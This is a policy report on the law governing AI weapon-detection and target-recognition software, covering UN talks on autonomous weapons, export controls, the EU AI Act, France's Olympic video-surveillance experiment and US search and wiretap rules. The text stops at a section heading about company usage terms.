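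States have not yet agreed which software counts as part of the weapon, so the boundary in the table is not firm. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) from December, required the weapon and its technical components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under that wording. Under the looser phrase "operating together", Sari argues, a sensor or an analysis program might count because it can feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Israel had supported a similar change for the opposite reason, telling delegates that it eased concerns about the "potentially broad scope" of functional integration, according to another United Nations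 transcript.

### When software only advises

A decision-support system informs a human decision about using force and does not carry that decision out. The people who use one must still follow all the rules on distinction, doubt, precautions and surrender. However, no treaty sets a minimum accuracy for such software, requires armies to test how it performs on civilians, or fixes how long a person must look before approving a target.

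The legal reviews required by Article 36 might fill some of this gap. A detector wired to a gun clearly needs review as part of the weapon. It is unclear whether the same detector on an analyst's screen is a "means or method of warfare" that also needs review. On Sari's broad reading of the September definition, states might have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons, though he doubts that states intended this.

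A useful review would test the model on the kinds of people likely to appear in its footage, including farmers with tools, armed shopkeepers and fighters with their hands up. The detector that Abedin and colleagues trained on military pictures scored zero on civilians, so it would fail if anyone proposed using it to choose human targets. New weights can suddenly change the error rate, so the review would have to continue after deployment. The December draft called for states to review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies targets, which would often include retraining a detector. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings, so outsiders would rarely learn whether it had done any of this.

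Under the same draft, states "should" conduct reviews in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, objected in March that article 36 already makes reviews an obligation. It wanted the whole passage to become the basis for legal rules.

Under the December draft, states should also test systems in realistic conditions, reduce bias in datasets and prevent automation bias as far as possible. These safeguards would suit decision-support systems well, but the draft applies them only to autonomous weapons. In its present form, it would require the least of decision-support systems, although automation bias is most likely there and is a risk whenever an analyst has to approve a system's label.

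### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's text went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. More than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress states had made but was enough to start with.

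The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist reports that they will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

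*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of it concerns closed meetings. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. A "framework protocol" emerged on Friday, but few delegates seemed to understand the term. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

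Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

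Russia has a point about the basic duties. An army that sends a drone to kill everyone with a rifle in an inhabited town would probably violate articles 48, 50 and 57 today, without any new treaty. Existing law is much less useful to an engineer or commander who wants to know in advance how much testing is enough, or how large an area a drone may search and for how long. Treaty supporters could meet that need with specific limits, as the December draft had begun to do. It proposed that states confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. The limit to objects would rule out a drone that targets riflemen, but not one that targets tanks.

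The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued for human control at the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026). Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in the FDFA's *Press releases* (2026). States now have a mandate to draft a text, which they lacked before, but Russia and the United States can still veto its content and legal force.

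### The American directive and the voluntary declarations

American forces follow Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites in a working paper on target selection, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

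The directive exempts systems it calls semi-autonomous from the senior review, the department's most demanding check. These systems may find, track and prioritise potential targets and show them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. A rifle detector that marks people on a drone pilot's screen fits this description closely. If the detector is separate from any weapon system, the directive does not apply. Ordinary legal and testing requirements remain. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

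The documents that do cover decision support are not legally binding. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general and calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing, and training to help personnel avoid automation bias.

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced similar commitments. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A more detailed blueprint followed in Seoul in 2024, without China's support. The Swiss security policy office, SEPOS, said the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, aimed for practical measures within a multilateral framework. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

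## Do export controls cover recognition software, training data and published models?

Export controls apply to the seller at the time of a transfer, before the buyer uses the software. Emailing a file abroad or letting a foreign customer download it can count as an export, just as shipping physical goods does.

### How a control list works

A control list describes items in enough detail for exporters to tell whether their products are on it. If a product is listed, the exporter usually applies for a licence, and officials consider the buyer, the destination and the likely use.

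A munitions list covers military items. Equipment that also has civilian versions, such as a camera or a truck, usually counts as military if it was specially designed or modified for military use. A dual-use list covers items with both civil and military uses, and many of its entries set technical limits, such as the speed of a chip. Most weapon detection software seems to need no export licence even though it is dual-use, because the EU's list has no general entry for software that finds objects in video. A thermal camera sold with the software may well need a licence.

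Regulators would struggle to write a technical limit for weapon detectors. They could require a licence above a certain average precision, but the same detector can score far lower on footage from unfamiliar cameras. A seller could therefore test on footage that kept its product below the limit.

Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of the buyer or the intended use. For an ordinary detector, these end-use controls matter more than the control lists.

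### When a detector counts as military

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on common control lists. China and Israel are not members. The lists become legally binding only when a state writes them into its own law, as Ireland did in the *Control of Exports (National military export control list) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). These are the most relevant entries in the Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022).

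| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ML5 | Fire-control, surveillance and warning equipment specially designed for military use, including equipment for recognising targets and combining sensor data | An army's gun sight with a built-in rifle detector |
| ML21.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment | A detector rewritten to run in that sight |
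| ML21.b | Several other kinds of military software, including programs specially designed for military command and intelligence | A program that puts detected rifles on a brigade's targeting map |
| ML21.c | Software specially designed or modified to make unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment | A program that makes a shop-bought drone find and track targets for artillery |

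ML5 lists recognition and data fusion, but only for equipment specially designed for military use. A detector developed for schools therefore does not become military software when an army buys a copy.

Under ML21.c, software needs a licence if its developers designed it to give a drone a military function, even if the drone is an ordinary commercial product. This roughly separates software that sends a location to a weapon from software that sends an alert to a guard. A program that uses a detector's output to aim is much more likely to be controlled than the detector itself.

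Retraining is harder to classify. A company might retrain its school detector on an army's pictures of soldiers in camouflage. If the army will use the new version on its gate cameras, the company can argue that it has only adapted a security product. But if the new version is meant for a missile's guidance system, the company has modified software to operate military equipment. The list sets no threshold for how much retraining counts as a modification, so the national licensing authority has to decide.

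### Published software and basic research

Control lists exempt some material that is already public. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) and Global Affairs Canada's guide both exclude technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Separate notes exempt public software.

Under the Wassenaar definition, software is in the public domain if people can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. A download page that admits only approved users probably does, and a private licence that forbids passing the file on might too. A developer can therefore lose the public-domain exemption by screening users to prevent misuse.

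The exemption may not cover military software everywhere. The EU's note, in the copy on EU Monitor, applies to "Categories 1 to 9", the technical categories of the dual-use list, while the Australian note applies to all software controls on a list that includes munitions.

Basic scientific research means work done mainly to discover fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A study of how the human voice changes under stress might qualify, but a project to build a model that detects battlefield orders would not, even if a university ran it.

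Model weights do not fit neatly into Wassenaar's categories of software and technology. Wassenaar defines software as programs, or instructions that a computer can carry out, and technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Weights are numbers that a program reads. In January 2025, the United States created an entry, 4E091, that classed some weights as technology. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, far more than a weapon detector needs. In May 2025, the US government said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

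### The European rules for unlisted items

Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 covers unlisted dual-use items that may be intended for certain dangerous uses, mainly weapons of mass destruction and military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter needs authorisation if the authorities warn that an item may be intended for such a use. An exporter who already knows of such an intended use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.

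Article 4 defines military end use narrowly, as building the item into something on a national military list or using it as equipment to develop, produce or maintain listed items. A detector installed in an armed drone for an embargoed army fits this definition. The same detector on the army's ordinary gate cameras may not, because it isn't part of a weapon or used to make one. This part of the article applies only if the country is under an embargo.

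Article 5, the rule on cyber-surveillance items, applies to exports to any destination outside the EU. Exporters must notify the authorities if they find through their own checks that the buyer intends repression or serious abuses, in addition to responding to official warnings.

Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines on the article, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the item's design, though not its only possible use. Cameras that film people in public places fall outside the definition because they do not take data from information or telecommunication systems. Face recognition software that analyses stored video can fall within it, but only if it was also designed mainly for covert surveillance.

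By analogy, software sold to police for searching stored protest footage for everyone who carried a flagpole might qualify, while a live gun alarm at a stadium would not. A program that secretly intercepts telephone calls and searches them for spoken orders is a much clearer case, and may already be on the dual-use list. Exporters of general-purpose video search tools face the most uncertainty, since the same product can be used to find a lost child or a demonstrator.

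### The American rules

The US State Department controls exports of military items through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other exports. The State Department's US Munitions List includes fire-control systems and equipment for aiming weapons, along with directly related software and technical data. Exporting a model built for such a system therefore usually requires State Department permission, even for an allied buyer.

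Where an entry depends on the words "specially designed", the regulations can exclude software that its makers developed for both military and civilian products, provided they have documents from the time of development to prove it. A company that planned from the start to sell one detector to schools and air bases could therefore be better off than one that designed it for an air base and later began selling it to schools. An exporter who is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination. These rulings also help officials decide what to add to or remove from the list, according to the office that maintains it (DDTC, 2025).

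Software outside the Munitions List may be on BIS's Commerce Control List. If not, it normally falls into a residual class called EAR99, and the exporter can send it to most countries without a licence, though sanctions and end-use rules still apply.

BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) tightened the rules on exports to China, Russia and Venezuela. It treats an item as having a military end use if the item supports the operation or maintenance of military equipment, a broader definition than the EU's. Military end users include national police as well as armed forces. But the 2020 rule covered only certain items on the Commerce Control List, so it didn't apply to a detector classified as EAR99, which is not on that list. The United States has since added other countries, and in 2022 it extended the rule for Russia and Belarus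 to everything subject to BIS's regulations.

BIS's regulations do not apply to most published software, including software that anyone can download from a public website. One exception is files for making a gun, which remain controlled after publication if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This exception doesn't cover a model that recognises guns, because the model doesn't help anyone make one.

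The State Department's rules are less clear about posting material online. In 2013, the department told the company Defense Distributed to take down its printable gun files while officials decided whether it had needed permission to post them. A developer who wants to publish model weights made for a military targeting system could face the same dispute.

### The 2020 control on satellite-image software

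The United States once controlled a type of recognition software by name. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* created a temporary entry, 0D521, on 6 January 2020. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export controls extended for geospatial imagery software*, the entry covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of measured positions in space. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

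The entry was narrower than this description suggests, because the software had to have four features. It had to:

1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, from the imagery;
2. adjust those examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation;
3. train a network on them; and
4. use the trained network to find the object in other imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

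A finished rifle detector for a school's cameras would not have met the definition, because it has none of the training features and does not analyse geospatial imagery. A published set of weights would not have met it either. The closest match in this field would be a complete program that lets an analyst mark a few rocket launchers on a satellite image and then search a whole province for more.

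It is unclear whether the control is still in force. BIS extended it in 2021, and in 2022 extended it again until 5 January 2023. Under BIS (2021), any extension beyond three years required the under secretary to determine that it served national security or foreign policy, and to publish that determination. BIS (2022) reported that the United States had asked the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt a similar control.

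Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) explains that the software dropped to EAR99 if the government neither renewed its temporary entry nor created a permanent one. The regulations still contained a table for temporary entries in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, but the table can also hold other items, so an exporter has to check for a current 0D521 row and its expiry date.

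### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal lists 23 of them under AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

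According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China bans exports of the technologies in one part of the catalogue and restricts exports of those in the other, much longer part.

The model thresholds are far above the size of a weapon detector. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft restricts core large-model technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. That parameter threshold is more than 20,000 times the size of the largest network that Kim and colleagues tested on military sounds. The draft also restricts models trained on what China classes as "important data" and bans exports of those trained on "core data", whatever their size. These data rules could conceivably cover a small model trained on Chinese military recordings, if the draft's term for a large model includes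 it.

A recognition model could also be part of a controlled agent. One set of conditions covers systems that can plan at least 20 steps or run ten agents at once, control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of people on standard game tests. A program that directs a drone swarm might meet all of these. The draft would ban exports of such high-performance agents if their main use is in defence or another highly sensitive field. A rifle detector built into the program would then be covered as part of the agent, though perhaps not if sold alone.

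None of the thresholds 荣 lists is specific to recognising weapons or commands. But the article does not list all 23 technologies, so a more specific entry may exist, most likely under information processing.

China's July 2025 catalogue, as translated by CSET, already restricts "specialized speech recognition technology" for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages, but doesn't define "specialized". A developer in China who wanted to transfer the technology behind a Mandarin command recogniser might need permission under this entry, regardless of the new draft.

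The draft leaves out AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), it also excludes products made with the listed technologies, access to models through apps or programming interfaces, and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export. Developers who release restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence. Many rules leave unclear whether the upload that first makes a file public needs permission, and the automatic licence would settle this.

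### Applying the rules to four transfers

Suppose a company in Milan has developed a rifle detector for school cameras.

If a foreign army wants the standard product for its gates, the detector is probably not on the munitions list. The sale then needs authorisation under article 4 only if the country is under an arms embargo and the use meets the narrow definition of a military end use, although sanctions on particular countries may be stricter. If the company adds software that steers a drone towards each detected rifle, ML21 would probably apply, and the company would need a military export licence for almost any destination. An American company would usually need no licence to sell the standard product to an allied army, but would need one to sell it to Russia's. The October draft would not cover a Chinese company's finished product, though China's two separate dual-use lists could still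 apply.

The eventual use may not appear in the contract, since the army could later connect the gate version to a weapon. Licensing officials can demand a written promise about end use, but only if the sale needs a licence.

A sale to a foreign school will rarely need a licence under any of these rules, unless the school is a front for a sanctioned buyer or the company learns that the school will pass the software to an embargoed army for use in weapons. A licence would not protect pupils from false alarms, because these rules do not require a seller to prove that its detector is accurate.

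If the company lets anyone download and share the weights, the exemptions for published software should apply in Europe, and BIS's rules would not normally cover an American release. The school detector was not on the dual-use list anyway. But weights developed for a missile's seeker may count as military software or technical data, so a developer should get an official ruling before uploading them.

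Article 4 could in principle cover published software, because it applies to items that are not on the EU's control list, and the public-domain note takes software off that list. But article 4 depends on an intended use in a particular country, which is hard to establish when a developer publishes a file for everyone. The intended use is much clearer if the developer emails the same file to an embargoed army and helps to install it in a drone, and the EU can also control that technical help.

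The public dataset by Kim and colleagues raises few problems because anyone can obtain it. Two universities might instead privately exchange labelled recordings of soldiers giving orders. Those recordings are not software under the Wassenaar definition, but they could be controlled technology if they were required to develop a listed military system. A collection of shouted words with many possible uses is unlikely to meet that test. Recordings of a particular army's radio traffic, made to train its targeting system, are more likely to meet it.

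A European university could not rely on the exemption for basic research if it aimed to build a command recogniser. The broader American exemption for fundamental research can include applied work, provided the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on doing so, so the contract between the universities matters as much as the recordings. In China, laws on sending data abroad could apply even if the technology catalogue did not. Meng offers the data behind TACTIC-GRAPHS to academics subject to authorisation, so it is probably not in the public domain in the Wassenaar sense. A university that receives the data would need to check export controls before sending it to another country.

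## What do civilian laws allow police, schools and public authorities to do?

Once a police force or school is running a detector on its own cameras, the relevant rules are ordinary civilian laws on AI products, surveillance, advertising, searches and eavesdropping, rather than export controls. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Military and mixed uses under the AI Act

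Under article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The reasons given in recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, are that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force and that each member state is responsible for its own national security. The recital also covers systems with more than one use. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

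Here is how the rules would affect the company in Milan that makes a rifle detector.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company makes a version only for army bases | No |
| Police borrow the army's version for one demonstration | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
| The company markets one version to both the army and the police | Yes, and the company must comply, though the army's own use stays outside the Act |
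| The army buys the school version and puts it on an armed drone | Not to the army's use |

A company therefore can't avoid the Act by adding a military customer. But an army can use a civilian detector for targeting without meeting any of the Act's requirements, and the laws of war set no minimum accuracy for the detector. The Act also doesn't define national security, so a government might try to stretch the term to cover its cameras at a protest.

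### A gun detector without face recognition

None of the practices that article 5 bans concerns weapons. The closest is police use of live face recognition and similar methods to identify people in public places, which the Act allows only in a few situations, such as searching for a kidnapping victim. This ban doesn't cover a detector that only draws a box round a rifle, because the detector doesn't identify anybody.

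Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. For education and law enforcement, it covers only particular tasks. The education tasks are admissions, marking, deciding what level of teaching someone should get, and detecting cheating in tests. The police tasks include lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, and assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime. An ordinary gun detector does none of these, so it is probably not high-risk.

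A detector that protects a waterworks or power station may be an exception, because Annex III includes safety components used in supplying water and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, links a "safety function" to the provider's stated purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. If a company advertises its detector for this purpose, the detector might meet that definition, although regulators could decide that monitoring a waterworks' gate is not part of supplying water.

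Providers of systems classified as high-risk must test their accuracy, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The oversight rules specifically mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply to software that marks exams but probably not to school gun detectors, even though an alarm can bring armed police to a child. Data protection law still applies to the video, but it isn't designed to ensure that a detector can tell a pistol from a phone.

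The Act does require any organisation that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, the duty was stricter, and organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. A school could now probably comply by offering a short course, even if some of the people who receive its alerts never practised cancelling one.

### Inferring emotion, intent or origin

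The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes physical and behavioural characteristics such as the voice. Recital 18 excludes software that only detects a gesture or a raised voice, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. The definition therefore covers a model that labels a person "angry" but not one that labels a movement "aiming". It would probably also cover Meng's "intent confidence", which draws on pitch and speech rate.

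Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school might argue that it monitors voices for anger to prevent a shooting. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly, as covering the protection of life and health but not property. Preventing a shooting fits that purpose, but the school would still have to show why it needed to score every pupil's voice all day. If the exception applied, the system would be high-risk. Police using the same software in the street would not break this ban, but their system would also be high-risk.

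The Act bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinion and several other characteristics, with an exemption for some police work. The list doesn't include region or nationality, so software that guesses from a voice that the speaker lives in Bangkok may be lawful. Even where the ban doesn't apply, software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin is high-risk under the Act.

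A threat score could also break the ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. A score based only on accent and tone of voice would be close to that banned practice. A visible rifle gives the police an objective fact to work from, but software they use to assess a person's risk of offending would still count as high-risk.

The bans relevant here have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the July amendment, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems on the market by those dates generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installed a voice-based threat score today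 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the high-risk rules applied, as long as the system broke none of the bans and its design did not change significantly.

### The French experiment

France has regulated weapon detection more directly. Its law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed police, fire services and the security staff of two public transport companies to use software to analyse video from large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The software could process footage from fixed cameras and drones at the venue, in the surrounding area and on public transport.

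A government decree lists what the software may look for. CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives the eight events:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- a crowd that is too dense
- the start of a fire

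The French law forbids the software from processing biometric data, including for face recognition, and from cross-checking its results against other files. The software can only send an alert to authorised staff, who decide whether it is right and how to respond. No one can face prosecution or any other individual decision based on the software's output alone. The law therefore explicitly requires a human to check any weapon detection at a French concert, which the AI Act probably would not.

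The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the scheme with reservations. One requires the prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

#### From 2025 to 2030

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, Parliament's first attempt to extend it failed that April, when the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the transport-security bill that contained it.

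A second attempt succeeded when the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), the final text for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, moved the experiment's end date to 31 December 2027. It also added civil liberties and ethics to the staff training and required an independently chaired committee to evaluate the experiment by 30 September 2027. It gave some municipal employees access to the alerts, under the constant supervision of a municipal police officer.

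In July 2026, without waiting for that evaluation, Parliament passed a broad public-order law known as RIPOST. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it in August. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that article 50 of the law extends the experiment to 2030. It also allows the software to be used around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Each authorisation can last up to three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

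#### Arguments for and against

Supporters such as Christian Estrosi, then mayor of Nice, point to the number of cameras. He said in 2024 that his city had 4,500 cameras but not 4,500 people to watch them. Riotton (2025), who reported on the Winter Games bill for a National Assembly committee, argued in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* for continuing the trial, saying that the conditions in 2024 had not allowed a full assessment of the technology. Some Winter Games events will take place in large open areas, so Riotton wanted tests in the Alps beforehand, for example at the 2027 cycling world championships.

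This is a good argument for more testing, but a weaker one for adding new kinds of places before the next evaluation. The new three-month authorisations could produce better evidence on false alarms than the short events of the first trial. Riotton had also accepted the 2027 end date, although it fell before the Games, because the constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited time. Seven months later, Parliament chose 2030. Socialist deputies had proposed keeping 2027, according to a sub-amendment published by the Assemblée nationale.

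La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps that normalises the technology without real public debate. It expects the renewable authorisations to become almost permanent in practice, and points out that officials have already classed Taylor Swift concerts as sufficiently at risk. A ministerial order will list the eligible buildings. The group had not seen a list when it wrote in September, but warned that the list could affect every town in France.

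La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic Video Surveillance* also argues that developers build police ideas of suspicious behaviour, such as standing still for too long or gathering outside a building, into the software. People who live or work on the street are the most likely to set off these alerts. The group argues that automation bias weakens the human check, since an officer can blame the machine for a bad decision. It warns that automated searches would make it easier for the police to follow political opponents, which used to take too many officers to do often.

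These objections do not all apply equally to weapon detection. Carrying a rifle through a concert crowd is not ordinary behaviour, and loitering is not on the official list. "A person on the ground after a fall" is closer to what La Quadrature du Net fears, because software may struggle to tell a fall from someone sleeping outside. The main problem at Cannes was that staff had more alerts than they could check, rather than automation bias. The argument that software makes searches easy is stronger. The current law forbids many such searches, but a city that has installed the software would need only a change in the law and new settings to look for something else.

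French law gives shops no similar permission. La Quadrature du Net reports that many supermarkets use software that looks for suspicious movements, although both CNIL and the country's highest administrative court have found it illegal. This suggests that the law is poorly enforced. RIPOST's drafters dropped a proposal to legalise the software.

### Accuracy claims and state laws in the United States

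The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers. In a 2024 case, the FTC alleged that the scanner company Evolv had exaggerated its product's ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a seven-inch knife got through a school's scanner in October 2022 and was then used to stab a student. The settlement bars Evolv from making such claims without evidence and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

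The same law applies to companies that sell camera software. A company that promises to detect every visible gun needs evidence for that promise. However, the FTC's case concerned what Evolv told its customers and didn't set a minimum accuracy for scanners. A company could sell a poor detector without deceiving anyone if it described the detector honestly.

Schools therefore have to judge quality for themselves. Maryland's House Bill 782, passed in 2025, required a two-year study to help them. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no system that was always right and concluded that a person must verify every alert. It planned to collect formal assessments of accuracy, bias, privacy and data ownership for a final report due on 1 December 2026.

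Its interim report also explains why schools might choose cameras over scanners. AI walk-through scanners cost about $100,000 each and need at least two staff per lane. Camera software costs about $3,000 per school to set up, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year, though only two school systems provided prices. At those rates, annual licences for 7,000 cameras would cost $700,000 to $2.1 million before any discount. Human monitoring can cost extra, so schools have a reason to cut back on it, even though it is the part of the system most likely to catch a mistake.

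The bill makes information about individual schools confidential. This may stop an attacker from learning where the detectors are, but it also prevents parents from using the study to find out how their child's school performs.

Other recent state laws cover government use of AI more generally. A Texas act in force since 1 January 2026 restricts government use of AI to identify people from biometric data without their consent. Like the EU's ban on live face recognition, it doesn't cover a detector that finds guns without identifying anyone. Montana's House Bill 178 of 2025 limits several government uses of AI and requires a person to review certain recommendations and decisions. Neither law sets a limit on error rates for weapon detectors.

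### When police may act on an alert

American police also need a legal reason to stop or search someone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable and had seen nothing suspicious themselves.

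A software alert is better evidence than an anonymous call in one respect, because officers can look at the picture. If they don't look, the alert's value as evidence depends on the detector's record at that site, which is poor if it raises thousands of false alarms for each real gun. The court suggested that officials might need less evidence for a protective search in a school or an airport. It did not decide how much less, and its reasoning about searches did not cover officers pointing guns at teenagers.

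Even a correct label may not show that anyone has broken the law. Maryland bans firearms on public school property, with some exceptions, so a rifle in a school corridor is good evidence of a crime. In a state that lets adults carry guns openly, a rifle on the pavement may be legal, so an alert that could justify a search at a school might not justify one there.

### Microphones and eavesdropping laws

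Adding microphones to a weapon detection system creates a legal problem that cameras alone do not. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept a spoken conversation if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it. One participant's consent usually makes the interception lawful under the Act, but about a dozen states, including Maryland and California, generally require the consent of everyone in a private conversation. Installing a microphone on a wall does not make someone a participant in the conversations it picks up, so the installer cannot consent on the speakers' behalf.

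The federal law protects the contents of a conversation, that is, any information about its substance or meaning. A sensor that reports only gunshots probably doesn't capture such information, while software that transcribes speech plainly does. Phrase spotting is harder to classify because the software has to analyse everything said near the microphone to find the words "open fire", even if it immediately discards the rest.

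Courts have disagreed about voices that street gunshot sensors picked up by accident. In *People v. Johnson*, a California court let prosecutors use such a recording. In *Commonwealth v. Denison* (2015), a Massachusetts judge excluded one as an illegal interception under the state's wiretap law. That law is particularly strict about secret recording, and the judge applied it even though a shout in the street is hardly private.

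Motorola's Halo 3C shows how these rules might affect a school. It looks like a smoke detector, and schools install it in toilets to detect vaping. It can also listen for gunshots and spoken keywords such as "help". If it checks for those words on the device itself and stores no audio, a school can argue that nobody has intercepted a conversation. A sign on the door would strengthen the school's case, because people who speak after reading it have arguably consented, though pupils have little choice about using the toilets.

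That argument depends on the device doing only what the school says it does. In August 2025, WIRED reported that two security researchers had found a way to take over a Halo 3C and listen through it live. Motorola said it was issuing a fix. An attacker who did the same in a school would almost certainly commit a crime, but the pupils would have no way of knowing that someone was listening.

A school could also cause problems by changing the keywords. Few parents would object to a sensor that recognises "help", but if an administrator could add the name of a teacher or a planned protest, it would report what pupils were talking about, and the school would find it much harder to deny that it was listening to their conversations.

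French cities have even less freedom to add microphones, because the 2023 law permits the analysis of images but not sound. In July 2024, an administrative court ruled against a plan by the city of Orléans to attach sound sensors to its street cameras. The city had argued that the sensors would detect only unusual noises, such as cries or breaking glass, and would not record conversations.

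## What restrictions do developers, licences and research venues impose?

Anyone who uses a company's general-purpose AI model rather than a specialised detector to search video for rifles has to accept the company's terms, which can forbid uses that the law allows. Researchers who release a detector or dataset can also set conditions in its licence, and conferences can reject a paper.

### What four companies forbid

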